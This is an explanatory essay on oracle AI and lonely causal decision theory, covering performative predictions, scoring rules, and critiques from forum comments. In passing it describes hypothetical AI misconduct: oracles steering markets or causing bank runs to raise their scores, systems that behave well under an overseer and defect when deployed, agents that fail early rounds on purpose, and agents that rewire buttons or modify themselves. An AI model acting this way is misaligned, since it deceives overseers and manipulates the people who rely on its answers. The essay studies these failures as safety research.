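# What an oracle AI loses when it treats other agents' decisions as unaffected by its answers

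## Why an oracle might be made to ignore its influence on people

In research on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied this design because a system far more intelligent than people could steer the future towards flawed goals, and an oracle has fewer ways to do so. They warned that the design still presents considerable challenges. One challenge is that people act on the answers, so an oracle can still change the world through its readers. One proposed remedy is to have the oracle choose its answers as if they could not change what anyone else decides.

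*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, 2023) illustrates the problem using a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts that prices will rise, which pushes prices up, and sell if it predicts a fall, which pushes them down. Either forecast would therefore come true if the oracle gave it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the problem of predictions that influence their own outcomes to a debate among economists, sociologists and philosophers, from the 1920s to the 1950s, over whether anyone can predict social events at all. Machine-learning researchers now call a prediction performative if publishing it changes the chance of the outcome it predicts. A forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it is a fixed point, or in everyday language a self-fulfilling prophecy.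 A system doesn't have to be superhuman to have this effect. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, point out that some predictive systems already steer the world towards certain outcomes, and they complain that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid little attention to this.

### How scoring for accuracy can reward steering

The usual way to get honest forecasts is to score them with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting what it believes. For example, the logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the forecast does not affect the outcome.

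When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecaster can raise its score by making the outcome easier to predict. Hudson and Treutlein give an example with two fixed points, in which announcing an 80% chance of event A makes the chance 80% and announcing 30% makes it 30%. Both announcements are accurate, but an oracle that maximises its expected score will announce 80%, because an 80/20 event is less uncertain than a 30/70 one.

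Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work with a less tidy case, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the paper prints probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, so an honest forecaster could publish any of the three. Under the logarithmic rule, however, the best-scoring forecast is roughly 97%, after which a run happens about 94% of the time. The oracle has overstated the danger and has also more or less caused the run. The rule doesn't account for the harm a bank run does. It favors the high forecast because of a small asymmetry in the curve, since publishing an extreme number can raise the chance of a run to about 95% but can lower it only to about 8%.

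Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores higher than the fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) reports a similar result for yes-or-no questions, and offers a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, scoring rules can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

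It is less certain whether a trained oracle would behave like this. If developers train it on historical records, which its forecasts can't affect, a system that reports its beliefs and one that seeks the highest expected score do equally well in training. They behave differently only when people start reading the answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists this as one way steering could arise without anyone training for it. Another is that the system learns to search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Hudson and Treutlein see some hope here, since reporting a belief takes fewer steps than working out which report would score best. But they would rather not rely on this, because the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

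### Choosing among answers that would all come true

An oracle with no interest in its score must still choose an answer in the stock-market case. Ideally it would pick the one that is better for humanity, but then somebody has to specify what "better" means and get the system to aim at it, which is the alignment problem that oracles were supposed to avoid. Hudson and Treutlein make this objection, and Heitzig makes the same point with the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Because her investors will also read the answer, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced, though 0.8 only precariously. The oracle's choice among these numbers affects the company's chance of success, and her question gives it no basis for choosing.

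Heitzig leaves the oracle's influence in place but removes its choice of answer by having a rule fixed in advance determine which set of probabilities it reports. Hudson and Treutlein instead want an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answer when choosing it. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as constant, so it has only one valid forecast to give.

They call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its answer without regard to any effect or correlation that the answer has with the world, and consequence-aware otherwise. An answer can be correlated with something it doesn't cause, such as the answer a second copy of the oracle gives to the same question elsewhere. The first copy's answer is excellent evidence about the second's, and an oracle that reasoned from that evidence could end up coordinating with its copies. A consequence-blind oracle ignores this correlation too.

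### The forecaster as a causal graph

A causal graph can show exactly what the oracle ignores. It consists of a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a rule that gives each variable's value from its causes. The graph for the stock market has four variables: the oracle's answer, the traders' orders, next week's price, and the oracle's score. An arrow runs from the answer to the orders, because traders read the answer, and another runs from the orders to the price. The price and the answer each have an arrow to the score, because the score depends on whether they match. Only the answer and the orders are decision nodes, meaning variables that represent an agent's choice.

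Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A CDT oracle traces the effects of answering "up" to work out its expected score, does the same for "down", and gives the answer with the higher score. Suppose that traders follow an "up" call so faithfully that prices rise nine times in ten, while a "down" call brings prices down only seven times in ten. If a correct call earns one point, "up" has an expected score of 0.9 and "down" has 0.7, so the oracle answers "up" regardless of how the companies are doing.

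Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) comes from a forum post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). An LCDT agent applies CDT after removing the last arrow on every path from its decision to any other decision node, including its own later decisions. In this graph, that removes the arrow from the answer to the orders. In the altered graph, the traders do whatever the oracle expects of them regardless of its answer, so the price has a single chance of rising, say 40%. The arrow from answer to score remains, so the oracle still gains by being right. Its expected score is 0.6 for "down" and 0.4 for "up", so it answers "down".

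According to Hudson and Treutlein, consequence-blindness for an oracle is equivalent to following lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). Like any causal decision theorist, an LCDT oracle treats what a distant copy does as a settled fact, so it ignores correlations between the copy's answer and its own. It also assumes that its answer doesn't affect other agents' decisions. This leads it to ignore its prediction's effects on the world, because other agents are what Hudson and Treutlein call "necessary intermediaries" between the prediction and the world.

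The equivalence holds as long as every answer goes to a reader who then decides what to do. It seems less likely to hold when an answer feeds straight into trading software, unless the system counts the software as an agent too. The 2021 post states that LCDT only rules out reasoning about effects on agents. An LCDT system that can act in the world may still plan far ahead, and even start building a factory, as long as no agent's decision comes between its action and the result. The equivalence therefore depends on the oracle only answering questions, and would not carry over to a system that can act in other ways.

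### Not wanting to influence people, and calculating as if one could not

An oracle that does not aim to influence people is different from one that calculates as if it had no influence, though the two are easily confused. What an oracle loses under the restriction depends on which of these is meant.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the first kind. Its proposed predictor forecasts the effects of its own published answers. If asked how likely a bank run is if the newspaper prints 90%, it would take the readers' reaction into account. But it is meant to have no stake in the result, so nothing in its training objective, its updates or the choice between saved versions of the model may reward it for what its answers bring about. Where several fixed points exist, a separate layer of ordinary code chooses among them by written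 criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on training to produce a predictor with no stake in the outcome. Bengio and colleagues bound the chance of getting a dangerous predictor by multiplying the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss by the degree to which training could concentrate on them by accident. They argue that both factors are small, but their argument depends on assumptions about training that a real system might not meet.

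LCDT is of the second kind, since it leaves the system's goal unchanged and edits the calculation that leads from the goal to an action. Evan Hubinger, defending the proposal in the comments under the LCDT post, wrote that an LCDT agent should certainly know that the causal chains through other agents exist, and that "it just shouldn't care about that". "Care" is slightly misleading, because an LCDT system could have a goal that is entirely about people and still calculate, when choosing an action, that none of its options affects what they decide.

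The restriction also doesn't make the system considerate. Joe Collman, another commenter, observed that such a system would accept arbitrarily bad side effects on people for a slight gain that didn't depend on them. A system that wanted to leave people alone would presumably avoid that. Hubinger agreed and said that LCDT was meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, not an aligned one.

### The aim of ruling out deception

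Making an oracle ignore its influence on people was originally meant to prevent deception. The LCDT post starts from the worry that nobody will be able to reliably detect deception by a system at least as capable as a person. Forbidding deception directly would require a definition precise enough to cover every manipulative trick, and writing one is nearly as hard as alignment itself. The post therefore proposes an over-approximation, a broader property that is easier to state and that excludes deception along with some harmless behaviour. This property is a form of myopia, which means roughly that the system does the obviously best thing now and does not bide its time.

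Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger argued in *Open Problems in Myopia* that a short time horizon alone is not enough. They imagine a button that gives a system one point in the current episode and takes away ten in the next. A system that values only the current episode should press it. But it may reason that its predecessor thinks the same way, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, leaving it nine points better off than if both had pressed. Such a system gives up reward now for the sake of a pattern across time, and deception in training has the same structure. Xu and Hubinger therefore proposed looking for a "dumb" decision theory that would not respond to such arguments.

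A test problem in the 2021 post shows how LCDT is meant to expose misbehaviour during training. A system does not know whether it is in training, with an overseer watching, or already deployed. Misbehaving in training earns one point and ends the run, while misbehaving in deployment earns four. A system that plans ahead therefore has reason to behave well until nobody is checking. An LCDT system assumes its behaviour does not affect what the overseer does, so it expects no gain from behaving well in training and misbehaves straight away. Hubinger sees this as the whole point of LCDT, because if a system misbehaves in deployment only when it also misbehaves in training, developers can see the fault and correct it before release.

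A system that ignores its influence on people ignores harmless influence as well as harmful. The post acknowledges that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a human to open a door, because it treats the request as having no effect. The same planning failure will occur wherever a tool or a collaborator is itself an agent. Predictions will also be less accurate, since an oracle that ignores its readers' reactions will misjudge a bank run caused by its own forecast. The system is also inconsistent, because its knowledge includes the fact that people respond to its answers, but it has to choose those answers using a model of the world in which they do not.

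## How the links to other agents' decisions are cut

LCDT uses two causal graphs. The full model is the system's best account of the world, in which its outputs influence other agents. The planning model is an edited copy with some arrows removed, and the system uses it only to choose an output. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes the general method, in which a system works out the best action in a world model designed to differ from the real world, then performs that action in the real world. In a comment under the LCDT post, Koen Holtman classed LCDT as a planner of this kind.

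### The procedure

Each variable in the full model has a rule that gives the probability of its values, given the values of its direct causes. If D is the system's output, LCDT chooses a value for D in five steps:

1. Take the full model, including the rules for how other agents respond to D.
2. Find every variable with an agent label, the mark that identifies decision nodes. The system's own later decisions have this label too.
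3. On each path from D to another decision node, delete the last arrow, which is the one that enters that node.
4. Give each node that lost an arrow a new rule, by averaging its old rule over the prior over the system's own outputs. This prior is a fixed probability π(d) for each output d that the system might give.
5. Work out the expected utility of each output in the resulting planning model, as CDT would, and choose the output with the highest.

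For a decision node H that D influences directly, the averaging in step 4 is

P\*(h | z) = Σ π(d) P(h | d, z), summed over all outputs d.

Here z stands for everything else that influences H, P is the full model's rule and P\* is the planning model's. If the output reaches H through an intermediary, such as a printed newspaper, the average is over what the newspaper would contain under π. In the planning model, H's behavior still varies realistically, but its probabilities are the same for every output.

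In the stock-market example, prices rise nine times in ten after an "up" call and three times in ten after a "down" call. If the prior probability of "up" is q, the planning model puts the chance of a rise at 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.6q, whichever answer the oracle is considering. The 40% chance in the earlier version of the example corresponds to q = 1/6.

For step 5, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity that CDT maximises as

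E[U | do(D = d), obs],

where U is utility, obs is what the system has observed, and do(D = d) means that something sets the output to d from outside, as an experimenter would. The probabilities come from multiplying together the rules of all the other variables while holding D at d. An LCDT system does the same multiplication, but uses P\* for the agents it has cut off. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, call it a soft intervention when one variable's rule changes and all the others stay the same. Their diagrams leave decision nodes without a rule, because the agent has yet to choose one. LCDT needs a graph that supplies a rule for everyone except the system itself.

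Step 3, if read literally, can also delete links between other agents' decisions. Suppose one trader reads the oracle's answer and a second trader copies the first. The copying is the last arrow on the path from the answer to the second trader, so Step 3 deletes it. This is unnecessary, because cutting the arrow from the answer to the first trader already isolates the second, and it loses the fact that the two trade alike. The post doesn't discuss this case, but it rejects a rival theory for failing to model how other agents interact, which suggests that the copying arrow should stay.

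### Two test problems

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* compares decision theories on a set of small problems. In one, Imitation, a human and the system each choose between actions A and B, and the system earns one point if the choices match. The system knows that the human picks A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. No arrow runs from the system's choice to the human's, so there is no link to cut and the planning model is the same as the full model. A has an expected score of 1/4 and B has 3/4, so the system always picks B. This is the right answer, since a system that mixed its choices in the human's proportions would match only 5/8 of the time. The set includes this simple problem because some intuitive proposals for a myopic decision theory fail it.

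Approval-Direction gives a different result. The system again chooses between A and B, but now a human looks at its choice and awards one point for A and nothing for B. The choice can affect the score only through the human's judgement, and LCDT cuts the arrow from the choice to that judgement. If the prior gives A a probability of p, then the human in the planning model approves with probability p whatever the system does. Both actions therefore have an expected score of p, so the system is indifferent between them for any value of p, even though its full model includes the fact that the human wants A.

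In a second version of Approval-Direction, the score comes from comparing the system's choice with the wanted action, with no human involved. LCDT then has no link to cut, and the system picks A. The system has the same information and goal in both versions, which differ only in whether an agent stands between the choice and the score.

Holtman applied this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect reward. If a person in the system's environment gives the reward, every policy looks equally good in the planning model, so the system stops responding to its reward signal. If the reward comes from a sensor that the system doesn't count as an agent, the system may perform very well while having less reason to manipulate people nearby.

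### What the system can still predict and influence

The cut removes only the link from the system's output to other people's choices. When a choice doesn't depend on its output, an LCDT system can still forecast it as well as any other system could.

Holtman's penalty kick example shows this, though he meant it to show that LCDT fails to prevent a form of deception. A robot footballer must shoot left or right, and the human goalkeeper must pick a side before seeing the shot. The robot shoots better to the left. Holtman reasoned that a sensible prior would therefore have the robot shoot left most of the time, that the goalkeeper in the planning model would expect this and tend to go left, and that the robot would then shoot right. He called this deception and suggested a random prior instead.

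Another commenter pointed out that the goalkeeper moves without seeing the shot, so no arrow runs from the robot's choice to the goalkeeper's. LCDT therefore has nothing to cut, the prior plays no part, and the robot decides exactly as a CDT agent would. Holtman conceded this and wrote that the prior would matter only if the game were repeated and the goalkeeper remembered the robot's earlier shots.

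Suppose the goalkeeper goes left 70% of the time, stops 60% of left-hand shots and 80% of right-hand shots when on the correct side, and never stops a shot to the other side. Shooting left then scores 58% of the time and shooting right scores 76%. An LCDT robot can work this out and shoot right, because doing so relies on predicting what the goalkeeper will do, not on changing it. An oracle can likewise forecast an election if no voter will see its forecast.

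The cut also applies only to what people decide, so the system can still change what their decisions lead to. Joe Collman imagined a system that expects someone to press one of two buttons and rewires them beforehand so that each does what the other used to do. The cut doesn't prevent this because it leaves the arrow to the wiring in place. One of the post's co-authors replied that the system would have no reason to hide the rewiring, since it doesn't expect anyone to react to it, so overseers could catch it in training. An oracle can't rewire buttons, so this gap matters mainly for other systems.

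Everitt and colleagues analyse another design, the counterfactual oracle. After each question, someone flips a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is zero whether or not it was right. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and once the truth is known a machine rewards the oracle with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. So the arrow from the answer to the world really is missing whenever the oracle is rewarded for accuracy. LCDT deletes an arrow that still exists, so its planning model is wrong about the readers. The counterfactual oracle avoids this error and needs no agent labels, but it can be rewarded only for answers that nobody uses.

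### Learning with the full model

According to the post, the cuts need not impair the system's learning, because they appear only when it decides. It can still keep and update an accurate model in which its outputs affect others. Evan Hubinger made the same point in the comments, saying that learning happens independently of deciding. Suppose a newspaper's oracle forecasts a 90% chance of a bank run, and depositors rush to withdraw their money. The oracle can record how strongly they reacted and revise its full model. This also changes the planning model, because step 4 averages over the revised reactions. But the oracle still cannot choose between forecasts based on the reaction each would cause.

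This answer is weak because learning often involves decisions of its own, such as which document to read or which experiment to run. Suppose an oracle can answer a question immediately and be right 60% of the time, or lose 0.01 points by looking something up first and be right 95% of the time. The lookup helps only by changing the later answer, which is one of the system's own decisions, so LCDT cuts the arrow from the lookup to that answer. In the planning model, the later answer is just as likely to be right either way, so the oracle declines the lookup to avoid losing 0.01 points, whatever its prior.

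Steven Byrnes raised a related worry in the comments. He argued that capable reasoning takes many steps, such as thinking about different aspects of a problem and gathering background knowledge. A system whose prior is that it will do nothing after the present moment has no reason to start, while one whose prior is that it will keep choosing much as it does now can start but can also make long-term plans. The lookup example suggests that the second prior may help less than Byrnes supposed, because it gives no reason to take a step that is useful only for informing a later decision. The post's co-author replied that an LCDT system could still think things through while simulating something else, but accepted that long-term planning would be a problem for one that had to solve problems directly.

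Whether the separation holds therefore depends on how the system learns. If an outside training process fits the full model to data that people have collected, the system makes no choices about its own learning, so the cuts don't interfere with it. If the system chooses its own reading or experiments, LCDT removes its reason to choose well. Developers could give those choices to a separate component that follows ordinary CDT. But LCDT wouldn't restrict that component, which might find that the quickest way to learn about people is to provoke them and observe their reactions.

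### Where the prior comes from

Step 4 requires a prior probability for each of the system's own outputs. The post admits that it isn't clear how to compute these probabilities, but argues that the prior makes no difference to the system's choices in any of its test problems. The prior can affect a choice only if the system can influence some later variable by a path with no agent on it, and an agent downstream of the system also influences that variable.

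An oracle scored for accuracy meets both conditions. Its answer has a direct arrow to the score, and the traders who read the answer also affect the score, through the price. The planning model puts the chance of a rise at 0.3 + 0.6q, so the oracle answers "up" if q is above one third and "down" if it is below. If the prior treats the two answers as equally likely, the chance of a rise in the model is 60%, and the oracle answers "up" instead of the "down" it gave earlier. Hudson and Treutlein wanted an oracle with only one valid forecast, and LCDT provides one, but only after someone has chosen a value for q.

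If q is set to the share of past occasions on which the oracle answered "up", both self-fulfilling forecasts become possible again. An oracle that starts with q above one third will answer "up", which raises q, so it will keep answering "up". One that starts below one third will settle on "down" in the same way. The starting value of q therefore determines which forecast the oracle gives, and that forecast still moves prices even though the oracle isn't trying to steer the market.

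Holtman asked whether the prior can depend on events before the decision. For example, an oracle might forecast runs on many banks. If its prior can depend on each bank's accounts, the planning model will predict nervous depositors at weak banks, where the oracle usually gives alarming forecasts, and calm ones at sound banks. If the prior has to be the same for every bank, the planning model will predict the same mix of the two reactions everywhere. Holtman saw the prior's freedom to depend on earlier events as a setting that designers could adjust to trade off suppressing manipulation against useful performance. He also noted that a model of many decisions gets unwieldy, because averaging over ten later decisions adds ten new sub-diagrams to the graph.

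He suggested instead keeping the arrows that lead into other agents' decisions, cutting the arrows that lead out of them, and putting in each agent's place a new variable that predicts its behaviour from earlier events. This makes the graph easier to draw but still requires a prior. A predictor fitted to past behaviour has already averaged over the oracle's past answers, so those answers act as the prior even though nobody chose them.

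### Who counts as an agent

In the post's test problems, each decision node is already labeled. A real system would need a way to obtain these labels, and all of LCDT's guarantees fail if the labels are wrong. A system that models a person as small mechanical parts, none of which is an agent, could deceive that person freely. One commenter imagined such a system concluding that it could never influence an agent but had found inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produced the results it wanted.

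Holtman thought labelling would be easy in a hand-written model of a game and hard in an opaque, machine-learned model. A single variable in a learned model might describe a whole room, including vases, conveyor belts and people, and somebody would have to separate the people from the rest. He still expected imperfect labels to suppress some kinds of manipulation.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a test that could replace guesswork about what counts as a decision. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse can go left or right across ice, and cheese is usually on the right. If the cheese is moved to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse goes left instead. But if its choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the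 cheese doesn't change what it does. This pattern shows that the mouse's choice is a decision. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would fail the test, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Several of their results make trouble for LCDT:

- **Borderline systems.** A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, so it is not an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Whether an oracle should ignore its influence on a trained trading program depends on where the modeller draws this boundary.
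- **Missing variables.** If a model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the test labels those effects as decisions. How finely the model divides up the world can also affect whether it finds any agents at all.
- **Missed agents.** The proof that the test labels everything correctly assumes that each agent's decision leads to its own payoff. Kenton and colleagues give a case in which an agent's choice affects only somebody else's payoff, while its own payoff depends on what the other agent does. The test wrongly classes that choice as an ordinary event, so LCDT would leave the arrow to it in place.

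They also describe a content recommender that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of its user, rather than real clicks, so that it has no reason to change the user's opinions. If developers trained the user model on past clicks, its predictions already reflect how recommendations change people, and a recommender that maximises them is again adapting to its influence on the user. An LCDT system could have the same problem if it cuts every arrow to real people but still pursues a score from a learned predictor of people, which is not labelled as an agent.

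Labelling more things as agents makes the restriction safer but the system less capable. Suppose the oracle's answers go to trading software instead of human traders. If the software isn't labelled as an agent, the oracle steers the market as a CDT oracle would. Labelling it stops the steering, but also prevents the oracle from planning to get anything done through that software. If everything that responds to the oracle's outputs were labelled, the oracle would rank all outputs equally, unless its score depended directly on its answer.

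An unnecessary label makes the system visibly worse at its work, but a missing one leaves a motive to manipulate that may not show until the system acts on it. This is a reason to label generously. The post suggests teaching the system to apply labels as people do, since people tend to see agents in more places than they need to.

### Cutting fewer arrows, or more

The post also considers two variants that keep the same labels but cut different arrows. One of them, LCDT[N], lets influence pass through N decision nodes before cutting it, so LCDT[0] is ordinary LCDT, and as N grows the theory approaches CDT. Even LCDT[1] brings back the behaviour that LCDT was meant to prevent. In the Iterated Imitation problem, a system earns points for matching a human over several rounds, but if it gets every early round wrong, the human copies its move in the last round. Matching in that round earns enough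 points to make deliberate failure worthwhile. An LCDT agent still matches the human each time, whereas an LCDT[1] agent fails the early rounds on purpose. The LCDT[1] agent also modifies itself in most of the problems that allow it, and it doesn't always misbehave openly in the test with the overseer, because it expects its behaviour to affect what the overseer does.

Symmetric CDT cuts the arrows between all decision nodes, as if every other agent used LCDT too. A system using it can't model people influencing one another, so it would badly misjudge a committee or HCH (a chain of humans consulting humans), where each person's answer depends on what the others have said.

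## Why the resulting picture of the world contradicts itself

LCDT treats another person's choice as independent of the system's output, but an output can also change which options the person has. If those options depend on what the system did a moment earlier, it is unclear how the system can treat the person's decision as independent of its action. Steven Byrnes raised this problem in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*.

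Adam Shimi, who co-wrote the post, answered that the system averages over options just as it averages over choices, so it predicts the same mixture of options whatever it does. Intuitively, he wrote, the person already has some model of what the system will do, and nothing the system does can change that model. It is easy to imagine that a person's expectations stay fixed, but harder to imagine that their options do, because options depend on physical things that an output may destroy.

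### The burnt kite

Joe Collman illustrated the difficulty with a person flying a kite. The system can either remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The person can then move the kite left, move it right, or gesticulate angrily, but after a fire only the gesticulating is left. Suppose the system's prior gives burning a 10% chance, and a person who still has a kite is equally likely to do each of the three things. Averaging over the prior gives

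P\*(person moves the kite) = 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6

P\*(person gesticulates) = 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4.

The planning model uses these figures for both outputs. But a kite isn't an agent, so the model keeps the arrow from the output to the kite. When the system considers burning the kite, the planning model therefore assigns a 0% chance that the kite exists and a 60% chance that the person moves it.

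This breaks the basic law of probability that an event can't be more probable than another event it requires. Nobody can move a kite that doesn't exist, so the chance of moving it can't exceed the chance that it exists. Collman's example was a system 99% certain that the kite is gone and 80% certain that the person is still flying it, when the second probability can be at most 1%.

A different prior would help in this case. If the system were certain that it would burn the kite, the planning model would predict that the person gesticulates after either output, which is odd if the kite is intact but not impossible. No prior helps when each output rules out something that the other allows. Suppose a system must lock either the left or the right door of a room, and the person inside leaves by the open one. If the prior probability of locking the left door is q, the planning model predicts that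 the person leaves by the right door with probability q and by the left with probability 1 − q, whichever door is locked. The predicted chance that the person walks through a locked door is therefore 1 − q if the system locks the left door and q if it locks the right. These add up to 1, so any prior that makes the contradiction less likely for one door makes it more likely for the other.

### From no influence on agents to no influence on anything

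Collman went on to argue that the problem affects nearly everything a system might do, not just kites. His argument runs as follows:

1. Any action that has consequences changes, perhaps very slightly, the options that some agent will have later.
2. An LCDT system has to treat other agents' options and choices as independent of its output.
3. If its model is coherent, the system must therefore conclude that an action which would change someone's options has no such effect. Burning the kite, for example, must fail to burn it.
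4. By step 1, this applies to every action with consequences, so the system must conclude that it influences nothing.
5. A system that influences nothing has no reason to prefer one output to another. The only way to avoid this is to have an incoherent model.

Step 1 is plausible for a detailed model of the real world, and Collman claimed it only for "most worlds". It is false for some small models, such as the post's Imitation problem, where the system's choice affects only a score, so no agent's options change. The contradiction is also slight when an action has only a slight effect on an agent's options. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the kite, the planning model assigns a probability of 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.0006, to the impossible case where the person moves a kite that is gone. That would rarely affect a choice unless the model attached an enormous score to the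 impossible case.

Designers could avoid step 2 with a gentler cut that lets the person's options change but holds fixed how the person chooses among them. Collman noted that a system can coherently assume that a person ignores its actions when choosing among given options, because this only requires a strange assumption about how the person thinks. With this cut, the person would certainly gesticulate after a fire, as in reality, and the contradiction would disappear.

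But the gentler cut also restores the system's motive to take away people's options, though not its motive to persuade them. Suppose the system earns a point if the person gesticulates. Under ordinary LCDT, burning the kite and remarking on the weather both have an expected score of 0.4, so the system has no reason to burn the kite. Under the gentler cut, burning it has an expected score of 1 and the remark has an expected score of 1/3.

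Step 3 describes what coherence requires, but an LCDT system calculates something different. Setting the output in a causal graph changes only the variables downstream of it, so the system never works backwards from the person's unchanged options to the conclusion that the kite must have survived, and it ends up with the incoherent model.

Causal models can contradict themselves without any cut. In an example from *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023), a standard causal model lets someone set LDL cholesterol to 120, HDL to 70 and total cholesterol to 180, although the two kinds add up to 190. The paper adds a list of the combinations that can occur, and an operation that disconnects a variable from its usual causes so that only the list constrains it.

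Their additions suggest two ways to make the kite model coherent, both starting from a constraint that nobody moves a kite that doesn't exist:

- The system could discard the impossible cases and rescale the rest. After a fire, only the 40% of cases with gesticulating survive, so the person gesticulates for certain. The system's output now affects the person's decision, which is the influence that LCDT was meant to remove.
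- The system could disconnect the kite from the fire. The kite then exists whenever the person moves it, so burning it fails at least 60% of the time.

The second way leads to Collman's step 4, but his conclusion there is slightly too strong. A system could coherently expect the kite to burn and someone to replace it before the person next wants to fly it. It could also expect to affect things that nobody's options depend on. These exceptions are of very little use to a system meant to build a factory, but an oracle may need only the arrow from its answer to its score to choose an answer.

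Step 5 holds for any system that expects to have no effect at all, since all its outputs then have the same expected utility. Collman called such a system a "pure nihilist". He challenged the defenders to describe a case where an LCDT system changes a person's options and still draws coherent conclusions about the combined result. Shimi replied that no such case exists. He thought the real disagreement was over whether a useful system has to handle situations where it changes people's options, since imitating HCH doesn't require changing them. Collman answered that almost any action changes people's options as a side effect, even when the task doesn't require it.

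### Two graphs that agree until the cut

The planning model's conclusions can also depend on how someone drew the full model. Collman compared two graphs of the kite example. In the first, burning affects the kite directly and separately affects the person's options. In the second, burning affects the person's options, and the kite exists if and only if the person could fly it. Before the cut, in both graphs the kite is gone after a fire and intact after a remark about the weather.

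Suppose the system treats the person's options as part of the person's decision, as Shimi proposed, and cuts the arrow leading into them. In the first graph, the kite still has no chance of surviving the fire, and this graph contains the contradiction. The second graph is coherent, but the options in it no longer depend on the output, so the kite exists with probability 0.9 whether or not the system burns it.

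Being able to fly a kite doesn't cause the kite to exist, so the second graph might seem wrong. An experimenter could show this by forbidding the person to fly the kite and observing that it is still there, but a system that learns by watching may not have the results of such an experiment. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, note that observational data generally don't determine a unique causal diagram. Even a known equation may leave the causal direction open. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) points out that when one constraint links two variables, a modeller can take either as given and derive the other.

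The choice of graph can also affect what the system does. Collman imagined an LCDT system that could delete itself to free up memory. If the graph has an arrow straight from deletion to available memory, deletion looks useful. The harm doesn't count against it, because the system assumes that its future self will give the same outputs either way. If the arrow instead runs from deletion to the memory its future self uses, and from there to available memory, the system assumes that deletion won't change how much memory its future self uses. It then has no reason to delete itself, because doing so appears to free nothing.

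The same thing can happen to a forecasting oracle. In the stock-market example, we use the same figures as before, including a prior of 1/6 for "up", and assume that the price rises whenever the traders buy. A modeller could describe the traders' decision either as buying or selling, or as following or defying the forecast. In the full model, with all its arrows, both descriptions give the same chance of a rise after each forecast.

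If the traders' decision is defined as whether to buy or sell, the price in the planning model rises 40% of the time after either forecast, as before. If it is defined as whether to follow or defy the forecast, the traders follow "up" nine times in ten and "down" seven times in ten, or about 73% of the time overall. Following still means buying after "up" and selling after "down", so the price in the planning model rises 73% of the time after "up" and 27% after "down".

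An oracle scored for accuracy would answer "down" under the first description and be indifferent under the second. An oracle that wanted high prices would be indifferent under the first, but under the second it would announce "up" to raise them. The oracle then again has a motive to steer the market, even though the agent label is correct and LCDT has cut the correct arrow. To prevent this, designers would also have to control how the model describes people's decisions, and the post gives no rule for that.

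### Three meanings of "inconsistent"

Some of the disagreement in the comments comes from people using words like "incoherent" for different faults.

Shimi denied that the model's probabilities contradict each other. A causal graph with a rule for every variable gives a single probability to each combination of values, and these probabilities always add up to 1. The kite model gives 0.6 to the combination "kite gone, person moves it". The cut graph doesn't rule this out, because the fact that people need a kite to move one was part of the person's old rule, which LCDT replaced. Shimi argued that the system can't detect a contradiction when deciding, because the graph it uses lacks the knowledge that would reveal it.

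This is right about the graph as mathematics. The graph breaks the law of probability only once someone specifies what the variables mean. Collman first wrote of "a contradiction in my world model", but he later agreed that LCDT's models are coherent in their own terms. He explained that by an incoherent model he meant one with no clear mapping back to a distribution over real worlds. This is a second kind of fault, in which no possible world matches the model.

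Whether the kite model has this second fault depends on what "moving the kite" means. Koen Holtman imagined the person miming after the fire, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. He found this weird but didn't think "contradiction" was the right word for it. On his reading, the decision is only an attempt to move the kite, and a person can attempt that without a kite. The same reading works for the locked doors, since the person can walk up to a locked door and push. It doesn't work when the output removes the agent, because a system that has deleted itself can't even attempt to answer, yet the planning model still has it giving its usual answers.

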